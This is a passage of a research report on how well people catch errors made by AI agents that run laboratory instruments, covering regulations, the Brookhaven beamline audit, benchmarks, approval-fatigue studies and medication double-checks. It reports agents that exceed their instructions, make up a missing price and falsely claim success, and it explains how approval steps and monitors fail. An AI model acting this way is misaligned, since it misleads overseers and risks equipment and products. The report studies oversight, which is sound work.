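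The high-risk duties will also apply later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In June, the EMA group asked European Commission staff to summarise what the amendment would mean for medicines.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
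| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Organisations that keep electronic records under FDA rules or submit them to the FDA | In force |
| Annex 11 | Manufacturers that follow the EU's GMP rules | 2011 version in force, revision pending |
| Annex 22 | The same manufacturers, when they use AI in production | Draft |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Mainly companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |

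Most academic research falls outside all four. The chemists in Toronto and the physicists at Duke chose to keep detailed logs, but another university laboratory could lawfully let an agent run an instrument with no audit trail. An academic group adopting a voluntary version of the drug rules could skip the formal signatures and still keep an append-only log that records the model, the limits and the state of each device.

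### When a signature becomes a formality

A scientist who signs 200 entries in one afternoon accepts responsibility for all of them, but may not have read any. Part 11 makes signing many entries easier, because the first signature in a session normally requires two forms of identification, such as a user code and a password, while later signatures require only one.

Named responsibility can also fail when the named person doesn't know what to look for. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026) to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. It had also sold products without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The owner told inspectors she hadn't known the law required this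 because the AI agent never told her.

The FDA held the company responsible anyway. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used to meet the manufacturing rules. David Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, calls the FDA's letter its first on manufacturing to cite inappropriate use of AI. The case concerned documents, not an agent running equipment. It settles who is responsible for an agent's advice, but the FDA acted only after the products had reached customers, and a signature from the same owner would have added little protection.

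Regulators mainly respond to empty signatures by concentrating review where a mistake would matter most. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity advises companies to review an audit trail as often as the rules require them to review the underlying data, for instance before releasing a batch. Where the rules set no frequency, it advises them to choose one based on how critical the data are, what other controls exist and how product quality could suffer.

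For a laboratory agent, this could mean that a person reads every changed limit, excluded result and refused request, but only a sample of the routine entries. The main Toronto campaign made 465 tool calls and would have produced about 15 events to read in full (one changed limit, two unusable wells and 12 refusals), which one person could review properly in an afternoon.

But a review of exceptions would have missed the wrong ratings at Bhandari's client, because nobody had changed, excluded or refused anything. The errors arose in routine work, and someone found them by comparing sites. A laboratory therefore also needs to check periodically for patterns, such as one instrument that always gives higher readings or one reviewer who never refuses a request.

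Draft Annex 22 also calls for monitoring the reviewer's own performance. Bhandari thinks most companies will find this harder than testing software, because they have little practice in showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft doesn't prescribe a method, but a company could add a few known faults to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. This would also show when the reviewer had started signing without checking.

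It is still unclear whether people work more carefully because a log exists, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends field experiments to find out. Even a careful reviewer may miss an error in a complete record.

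## Who catches agents' errors in laboratory studies

All four views on oversight depend partly on how many faulty actions and results a person would notice. No study of a laboratory agent seems to have measured this catch rate, but a few record who noticed which errors while agents ran real instruments. The most detailed is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, which a team led from Brookhaven National Laboratory released in November 2026.

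### One scientist and five agents at a beamline

The experiments took place at a beamline of Brookhaven's synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist worked with a team of Claude agents in three sessions, weeks apart, totaling more than 50 active hours. Most of the work mapped a film of tiny semiconductor rods, which pack either lying down in layers or standing up in a hexagonal pattern. The scientist wanted to know where each arrangement occurred, and changed the objective several times.

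A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the beamline, analysed the X-ray images, chose where to measure next and plotted the results as they came in. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and used established scientific software for the measurements and physics calculations. Setting up each session took about two hours, whereas a basic autonomous experiment at the same beamline had previously taken roughly six. The scientist wrote fewer than a fifth of the messages, and most of the conversation was between agents.

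The system saved all 4,794 messages. Afterwards, an auditing agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 used them to work out who had corrected whom:

1. It labelled each message by its purpose, such as "finding" or "error correction", without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes listed the corrections, meaning statements that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. If only one pass found a correction, two out of three further model checks had to confirm it.
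3. For each correction, the agent looked for the message that introduced the error, the message that first caught it and the message that reported a fix. Each of these links also needed two out of three checks to agree.

The audit found 392 corrections:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Lead agent introduced the error | 53 (61%) | 73 (45%) | 64 (45%) |
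| Specialist agents introduced it | 24 (28%) | 64 (40%) | 57 (40%) |
| Scientist introduced it | 5 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (5%) |
| No message introduced it | 5 (6%) | 16 (10%) | 15 (10%) |
| Lead agent caught it | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| Specialist agents caught it | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |
| Scientist caught it | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |

The lead agent introduced more errors than any other participant, but it also sent around 70 percent of the messages, so it was not necessarily more error-prone. It caught between 36 and 58 percent of its own errors, depending on the session.

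Excluding the two times they corrected their own mistakes, the scientist caught 16 of the 87 errors in the first session (18 percent), 13 of 162 in the second (8 percent) and 26 of 143 in the third (18 percent), or roughly one error per hour of work. The scientist caught about 12 percent of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions (3 of 24 and 8 of 64) and 26 percent in the third (15 of 57).

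In the second session, the lead agent's context window held only a fifth as much text as in the others, and the software had to condense its history 21 times, compared with once or twice. The specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs and caught 43 of its 73 errors. The Brookhaven team offers this as a possible explanation for the scientist's low share in that session, which probably had little to do with the scientist's attention. If the team is right, the share fell partly because the agents were making and correcting more mistakes among themselves.

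### What the scientist saw in the plots

The clearest example of a human catching an error comes from the third session. The lead agent had confirmed that the configuration allowed measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, but the scientist noticed on a live plot that the measured positions still fell on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. The setting was correct but had no effect. The agent that chose the positions then found the fault in its program and corrected it.

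The scientist caught this fault only by seeing where the beam had actually been. An approval step would have missed it, because the approval card would have displayed 0.01 mm, the right value, and a careful reviewer would have approved it.

The scientist also caught several other errors by inspecting results. The measurements had drifted towards the hexagonal arrangement when the aim was to study the layered one. After the scientist noticed this, the agents corrected a bias in how they chose positions. The scientist also spotted orientations fitted where the data had no valid peak, and one odd orientation value that the lead agent traced to the wrong image. In all these cases the program kept running and produced plausible numbers.

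This may be why the scientist caught a larger share of the specialists' errors in the third session, which had the most complex analysis and produced maps of rod orientation that an expert can judge by eye. The difference could also be chance, since the specialists made only 57 errors in that session.

The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors. The scientist once named the wrong data folder, and once gave a scattering peak position that was off by a factor of ten. Another time, the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. The analysis agent used a calibration sample to show that the scientist's figure for the sample-to-detector distance was inaccurate. Most of these errors can be found by listing files or doing a calculation, which agents do quickly and without fatigue.

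The agents made almost all the repairs. According to the audit, the scientist made one fix in three sessions, to the program that connected the agents to the beamline. In between 59 and 68 percent of corrections, at least two participants had a part in introducing, catching or fixing the error.

### Why these figures don't give a catch rate

The audit can count only the errors that somebody caught. A catch rate also depends on the number of errors that nobody noticed, which the transcripts don't show.

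In the third session, for example, the scientist caught 26, or 19 percent, of the 136 known errors that other participants had made or that had no clear source. If the agents made another 136 errors that everyone missed, the scientist's real catch rate was about 10 percent. But the scientist might have caught more errors without the agents. The audit credits only whoever caught an error first, and an agent that spotted a mistake within seconds took away the scientist's chance to find it.

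One standard way to estimate the number of missed errors is the method ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Two reviewers check the same work independently. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and both find 10 of the same errors, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, so it tends to underestimate the number of hard-to-find errors. It also can't work on the Brookhaven data, because the participants read each other's messages and the audit doesn't record who else would have caught each error.

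The 392 corrections also vary greatly in importance. In 146 of them, the only error was a false belief, such as a mistaken diagnosis, and nothing needed fixing. The audit classed 227 as operational, covering matters such as software and coordination, and only 47 as scientific. The total counts a misread status message the same as a bias that could have spoiled the map.

The audit may have credited some corrections to the wrong participants. Its two model raters agreed closely, but they were the same model with differently worded prompts. The Brookhaven team therefore had two OpenAI models recheck every correction. A correction failed if any link in it was wrong, including who got credit. One model confirmed 330 of the 392 corrections and the other confirmed 310. A human rater confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. So perhaps one correction in five or six contains an error. Among the corrections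 that both models confirmed, most still involved two or more participants.

People and models agreed less well on whether a contribution was operational, methodological or scientific. On 86 sampled contributions, a human rater chose the same label as the audit 66 percent of the time, which gives a chance-adjusted score of 0.46, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed 83 percent of the time on whether a contribution was operational or not, so the count of 227 is more reliable than the count of 47. The human raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they may not have been independent. Mistakes about who caught an error matter most for small counts. If three of the scientist's 13 catches in the second session belonged to someone else, the scientist's share would drop from 8 to 6 percent.

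These findings come from one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, and the Brookhaven team says they may not carry over to other fields or teams. A tired visitor who had never used the beamline might have missed the grid in the plot, and an expert in the rods might have seen the hexagonal bias sooner.

### Error rates without a reviewer

A benchmark can supply the denominator that the Brookhaven audit lacks, because its designers check every run whether or not anyone caught an error at the time. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks and ran each three times. An atomic force microscope measures a surface by moving a very fine tip across it on a small flexible arm, the cantilever. The tasks ranged from looking up a setting to taking an image and calculating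 the friction of the surface.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o did best, failing 29 percent of its 300 trials. Claude failed 52 percent, Llama 61 percent and GPT-3.5 67 percent. Most of GPT-4o's failures were in writing code. Faulty code often produces an error message, and the software let the agent use these messages to correct itself up to 20 times.

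GPT-4o failed to follow its instructions in about 6 percent of its trials, sometimes by doing more than it was told. In one case, it was told only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways that Mandal and colleagues considered potentially risky. They call this behaviour "sleepwalking". The code works, so no error message appears, and somebody has to compare the actions with the request to notice the error.

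The researchers considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because waiting for answers would slow the instrument down. Instead, they withheld the documentation for sensitive operations such as laser alignment. The study therefore measures how often agents go wrong, but not how often a person would notice or stop them.

All four models are also old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026), two researchers at the microscope maker Zeiss, tested somewhat newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on an X-ray microscope. They recorded 1,949 runs across 53 tests, partly in simulation and partly on real microscopes. Nearly every working version of the agent passed many of the simple tests, such as moving one part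 of the instrument, but most versions failed several of the long workflows.

In further tests on a real microscope, the agent had to measure a 3D-printed plastic object and count its internal defects. The correct count was five pores more than a millimetre wide. Counting was the least reliable step because the agent wrote new analysis code each time, while tested software handled the movements and geometry. A scientist with an unfamiliar sample wouldn't know the correct count and might not notice an error in a tidy-looking result.

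Johnson and Abshire also tried to predict which agents would pass which tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their best statistical model scored 0.78 when its data included other agents' attempts at the same test, but only 0.55 on tests that weren't in its data. A laboratory therefore can't rely on benchmark results to decide which new jobs need a scientist watching. Like the 2025 study, this one didn't measure what a human reviewer would have caught.

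### A bent tip and a jammed motor

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Boston College tested even newer models and deliberately gave an agent a fault to find. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 prepared the tip of a microscope that images single atoms. The tip has to end in a good atomic point, which the operator shapes with voltage pulses or gentle contact with the surface. Nobody can see the point directly, so the operator judges from the next image whether it got better or worse.

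During an initial apprenticeship, the agents had to ask permission before acting, and the operator watched and corrected them. In a later run, the agent's setup for a repeated shaking movement made each shake last far longer than planned, and the operator stepped in. After this training, the agents finished two runs without further human messages, in 71 and 116 minutes. A human expert checked the final images instead of accepting the agents' reports, and agreed that both tips were ready.

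Then the operator bent a tip on purpose and loaded it without telling the agent. The agent soon reported that it could see the atomic lattice. The operator looked at the image and rejected the claim. The agent kept working and noticed current spikes over smooth areas, which it attributed to a second point on the tip. It never worked out that the tip was bent, but it stopped once it had tried everything it could.

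The operator clearly caught a false claim of success. But this was an easy test of human oversight, because the operator already knew about the bend. Nobody tested whether a second expert, shown the same images without that knowledge, would have rejected the claim or diagnosed the cause. The operator also tried and failed to rescue the tip by hand. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data available to the agent may not have been enough to identify the bend.

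The second fault was an accident. The motor that moves the tip over long distances jammed, and at first nobody told the agent. The agent suspected that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it ordered longer moves. The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, which the agent couldn't change itself for safety reasons. Even then, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, the width of a few dozen atoms. The agent eventually finished the job, and an expert confirmed the result.

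Another agent, working with a fresh, straight tip, spent more than three and a half hours looking for a clean patch of surface, then gave up and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, and the agent succeeded 29 minutes later with almost no further work on the tip. The tip had probably been good enough already, so following the agent's advice might have meant discarding it unnecessarily.

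In each of these cases the agent detected a problem but misidentified its cause, and a person helped by supplying a fact or a physical action that the agent's tools couldn't provide. Similarly, experts at QuEra and Genentech and in the trapped-ion experiment redirected agents that were pursuing plausible but mistaken ideas. All of these experts were following the work closely, and most had helped to set it up, so they are probably better at catching errors than a reviewer who receives an approval request out of context.

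### Corrections that the agent keeps

A human correction is more useful if the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes agents at Argonne National Laboratory that store and reuse scientists' advice. When a scientist explains or corrects something, a background agent decides whether the advice is worth keeping and, if so, saves it in a database with the problem it solved. For each new task, the software searches the database for the most similar past advice and gives it to the agent.

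They tested the approach on an X-ray instrument and on a robot that makes thin polymer films, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Claude 3.5. The robot had to move a vial, then place a substrate in the coating station, and finally make a whole film using settings the agents had found in a scientific paper. Without help, every model performed much worse as the number of steps grew. Stored corrections improved the performance of all the models, mostly by correcting the order of their operations.

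The corrections helped much less with tasks that depended on reading an image. At the X-ray instrument, the agents had to find a bright, isolated particle by comparing two kinds of scan. Feedback taught them how to write the command that moves the beam, but it didn't make them better at finding the particle. o3 could find it consistently, but the other models struggled with or without feedback. Scientists may be able to explain a procedure once and not have to check it again, but if the agent misreads images, someone has to keep looking at them.

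Stored advice also preserves the scientist's mistakes. If the Brookhaven scientist's value, which was off by a factor of ten, had gone into such a database, the agent could have applied it in later sessions with nobody to question it. Vriza and colleagues filter out near-duplicate entries, but that doesn't remove false ones.

The robot's agents also asked for human approval before running their code. The study shows that human feedback can help by comparing the agents' performance with and without stored corrections, but it doesn't measure what share of the faulty code the approvers noticed.

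### Planted errors, but no human reviewers

Measuring how often reviewers catch naturally occurring errors would take a lot of reading, because recent agents get most routine plans right. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) had an agent write 65 protocols for simulated laboratories, and 63 needed no correction. One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the agent planned to mix colours without first fetching a beaker. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 1,600 protocols to find 50 faulty ones. The system requires a person to approve every action that changes something, but the study tested how well the agent writes protocols, not how well people review them.

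The practical solution is to plant known errors. A search found no study that did this with the people who review laboratory agents' work. Zhu and Cai's review points to a similar, broader gap in published work, which documents what agents can do more convincingly than it documents independent verification of the results.

Suitable test material already exists in *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes two collections of faulty biology protocols. The first has 2,000 test items, each made by putting one known fault into a sound protocol. A quarter have a wrong value or reagent, such as an incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C, and another quarter lack a critical step. In the rest, either two distant steps contradict each other or an exact instruction has become vague, such as "add an appropriate amount" instead of "add 500 microlitres". The second collection contains real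 mistakes from protocols by student teams in a synthetic biology competition. Li and colleagues used both to test AI systems. Domain experts helped to prepare the student protocols, but nobody measured how many faults an expert would find unprompted.

The closest thing to the missing experiment comes from psychology, and its reviewers were also AI systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they caught partly different errors. Litvak had created all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake.

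The forgotten beaker was also an omission, as are the 500 missing steps in the biology protocols. A missing step leaves nothing odd on the page, so people may find such errors hard to catch too, though an experienced bench scientist who pictures each movement might do better than a model. A laboratory could easily test this by giving its approvers 50 faulty protocols mixed in with sound ones. If they caught 25, the true catch rate would probably lie between 36 and 64 percent, which is imprecise but much more than anyone knows now. Because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, the test would also have to count false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

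## What research on human checking says about approval steps

Researchers have planted errors in the work of coding agents, office assistants and hospital nurses, and counted how many the reviewers caught. None of those reviewers was approving a command to a laboratory instrument, so the results are only an indirect guide to how many errors laboratory approval steps would catch.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

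Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate is evidence of carelessness only if somebody knows the share of faulty requests, and for everyday coding nobody does. If 3 percent of requests were faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. In the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, people noticed faults in two plates out of 480, and at that rate a perfect reviewer would approve 99.6 percent. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude put to them, so they evidently read some of what they were asked to approve, although a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single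 command does.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the request. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

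This is a bleak result, because a tester only had to read the command to see that it was dangerous. Scientists may do somewhat better, since they could be approving the use of their own last sample, whereas the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them. Anthropic published the result while making the classifier its default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. The decline over a session may also partly reflect a change in who was answering, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and may make up more of the later responses.

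The pace of requests also matters. At the pace of the Toronto injections, the fiftieth approval request would have come after more than 32 hours. The kind of fatigue Anthropic measured is a bigger danger when an agent asks for approval of every tool call. With a slow instrument, the harder problem is having someone available to answer, as QuEra's overnight pauses showed.

### How people escape the requests

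Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many then set the agent to stop asking for approval. Anthropic found that by the summer of 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Experienced users rely on approvals less but step in more. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving steps beforehand to watching and intervening, which may be a sensible use of attention. Anthropic's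 own account, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of them were probably adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had set.

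*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information (a few cases had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Likewise, a scientist who approves a laser alignment script by its name authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they can't show how often an approval step prevented it.

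### Why careful reviewers still miss errors

Even when people check, they often use a check that couldn't have found the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied tests despite containing a defect. The participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 percent. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

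In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

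Someone reviewing a plate design that has already passed a schema check is in much the same situation. Rerunning the schema check would not have caught the fault in the Ginkgo plate that contained only glucose and ribose, but a reviewer who listed the contents of a single well and asked whether they could make protein would have seen it at once.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe two tendencies behind such misses. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise decades of findings that people monitor reliable automation less, which is called complacency, and defer to its recommendations instead of looking for their own evidence, which is called automation bias. Trust, workload and the system's reliability affect how strongly people rely on it. Reviewers may therefore check a better agent less carefully, because they see fewer failures to keep them alert.

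The programming study suggests how quickly this can happen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about the speed, though it fits the older research.

An agent's account of its own steps can make human checking worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. In the first, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and day tickets. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three of the six users noticed. In the second, people who had accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39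 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but the tasks differed.

The researchers then built a better display around that list and tested it on 12 new people, who found errors faster with it. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. Confidence among those who wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A laboratory that adds a tidy summary to its approval cards could easily end up with faster, more confident reviewers who make about as many errors.

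### Showing the evidence with the request

Some information does help, especially when the fault lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both permitted. In a laboratory, a request to inject well C4 would look just as harmless if the agent had put the wrong buffer in that well an hour before.

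They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Faulty requests caught | Sound requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The description and its exact inputs | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
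| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the gain came from giving reviewers more facts. The last display's advantage over the plain log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage to a 4-point disadvantage. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using either display approved 7 of 30 faulty requests. That is a concern for laboratories, where a sample may pass through a dozen steps before anyone measures it.

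These catch rates are probably higher than a working laboratory would achieve, because half the requests were faulty, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. Faults in a working laboratory are rare. Anthropic's testers saw only one faulty request per session, and they caught 14 percent of those requests. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the rarity of faults probably made some difference.

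### Fewer requests and rules written in advance

The one controlled comparison of sending people fewer requests to reduce fatigue doesn't show a benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied all 18. A second saw only the 10 that an AI model had forwarded, including all seven excessive ones. A third wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

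People who judged all 18 requests blocked 60 percent of the excessive actions. Those who saw only 10 blocked 54 percent, and those who wrote rules blocked 40 percent. Seeing fewer requests evidently didn't make people more careful, though 18 requests in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times out of three. Campaign limits that only trigger another request could fail in the same way. This concern doesn't apply to a cap that software enforces, like the one on injections in Toronto.

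The 60 percent isn't a pure catch rate either, because people may have welcomed some of the extra actions. In the group that judged everything, for example, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long used second human checkers, and many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately verifies details such as the drug and the dose. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other the expected answer, and the second nurse confirms it.

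The best recent evidence is a randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations with errors planted among the medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, while pairs checking independently caught 77.7 percent but took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

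If the second nurse had caught 66.3 percent of the errors the first one missed, the pair would have caught 89 percent. Adding a second nurse did improve detection, but by less than that. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, so two checkers tend to miss the same ones. The trial also found social loafing, meaning people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses early in their careers caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

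Among nurses with at least five years of clinical work, the catch rate was 63 percent alone and 83 percent with an independent double-check. Among less experienced nurses, the rate was 73 percent alone and 67 percent with the double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. A laboratory that adds a junior technician as a second approver may therefore gain nothing.

Results outside this trial are mixed. In an earlier randomised simulation, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. Results from real wards are less encouraging. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double-check, nurses rarely did it independently,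 and it had no significant link with fewer errors. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. At that rate, a hospital prevents one error for roughly every 1,160 double-checks.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies and insufficient evidence that double checking reduces these errors. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, published in Hospital + Healthcare, some researchers argue for ending the requirement to double-check. They cite an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after hospital staff stopped mandatory double-checks of high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay didn't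 increase.

The lesson about independence is probably the most useful one for a laboratory. An approval card primes reviewers by showing them the agent's answer before they have formed their own. For a few important decisions, the software could have the scientist enter their expectations first, such as the largest volume and the number of injections, then show the agent's draft limits and highlight any differences. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. They take extra time, so they are better suited to approving a campaign than to approving each injection within it.

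It also helps explain why single nurses caught 66 percent of planted errors and Anthropic's testers 14 percent. The nurses were doing a familiar professional task, comparing a medicine with a written prescription item by item. An approver with the protocol open beside the request can make a similar comparison. But people don't always follow a checklist. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with eight planted errors and hazards, participants typically handled six correctly but carried out only one of the seven items in the formal double-check.

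### When reviewing fewer requests catches more

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests during a campaign, eight of them (2 percent) are faulty, and each review takes 30 seconds. The catch rates below are illustrative, but they are close to the best and worst that Hossain and colleagues measured.

| Arrangement | Faults caught | Faults missed | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 requests, catch rate 75% | 6 | 2 | 200 minutes |
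| All 400 requests, catch rate down to 40% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 200 minutes |
| The 40 riskiest requests, catch rate 75% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 20 minutes |

In the third case, software ranks the requests by risk, and the top 40 contain six of the eight faults. The reviewer misses 1.5 of those six on average, and no one checks the other two.

A reviewer who stays alert for all 400 requests does best. Selective review wins once fatigue has lowered the catch rate far enough. If s is the share of faults in the selected group, c₁ is the catch rate on that group and c₂ is the catch rate when reviewing everything, selective review catches more faults when

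s × c₁ > c₂

Here s and c₁ are both 0.75, so selective review catches 56 percent of the faults. Full review does worse if its catch rate is below that. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 14 percent, and at that rate a person reviewing all 400 requests would miss about seven of the eight faults.

Selective review also blocks fewer sound requests. With the best display in the Hossain study, people refused 14 percent of sound requests. At that rate, a reviewer who checked every request in a campaign would refuse about 56 of the 392 sound ones while stopping six faulty ones. A reviewer who checked only the 40 riskiest requests, 34 of which are sound, would wrongly refuse about five.

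These results depend on the ranking. Even a reviewer who caught every fault in the top 40 would miss the two outside it. If the top 40 contained only four of the eight faults, the reviewer would catch three, slightly fewer than the tired reviewer who looked at everything. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 40 would contain 0.8 faults on average, and more than seven would get through.

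Doubtful cases are easier to identify with some agents than with others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. A laboratory that chooses an agent by accuracy alone could therefore have to review about a third more cases.

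A ranking is also likely to reflect known hazards, such as high temperatures or scarce samples, so an unfamiliar fault would tend to be among the other 360 requests. Reviewing a random 20 of those would take ten minutes and would rarely catch anything in one campaign, but over many campaigns it would show whether the ranking was missing faults.

The calculation also counts all faults as equally bad. Selective review is better than the count suggests if one of the six selected faults would wreck a laser and the two unreviewed faults would each waste a $100 test. It is much worse if the fault that would wreck the laser goes unreviewed.

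### Using planted errors to keep reviewers honest

A laboratory can't do this calculation until it knows its own catch rates. Anthropic's method would work well for approval cards. The software would change what the card displays, for example from 50 to 500 microlitres, without changing the real command. It should hold the real request until the test is over, so that a reviewer who rejects the fake one can still judge the real one.

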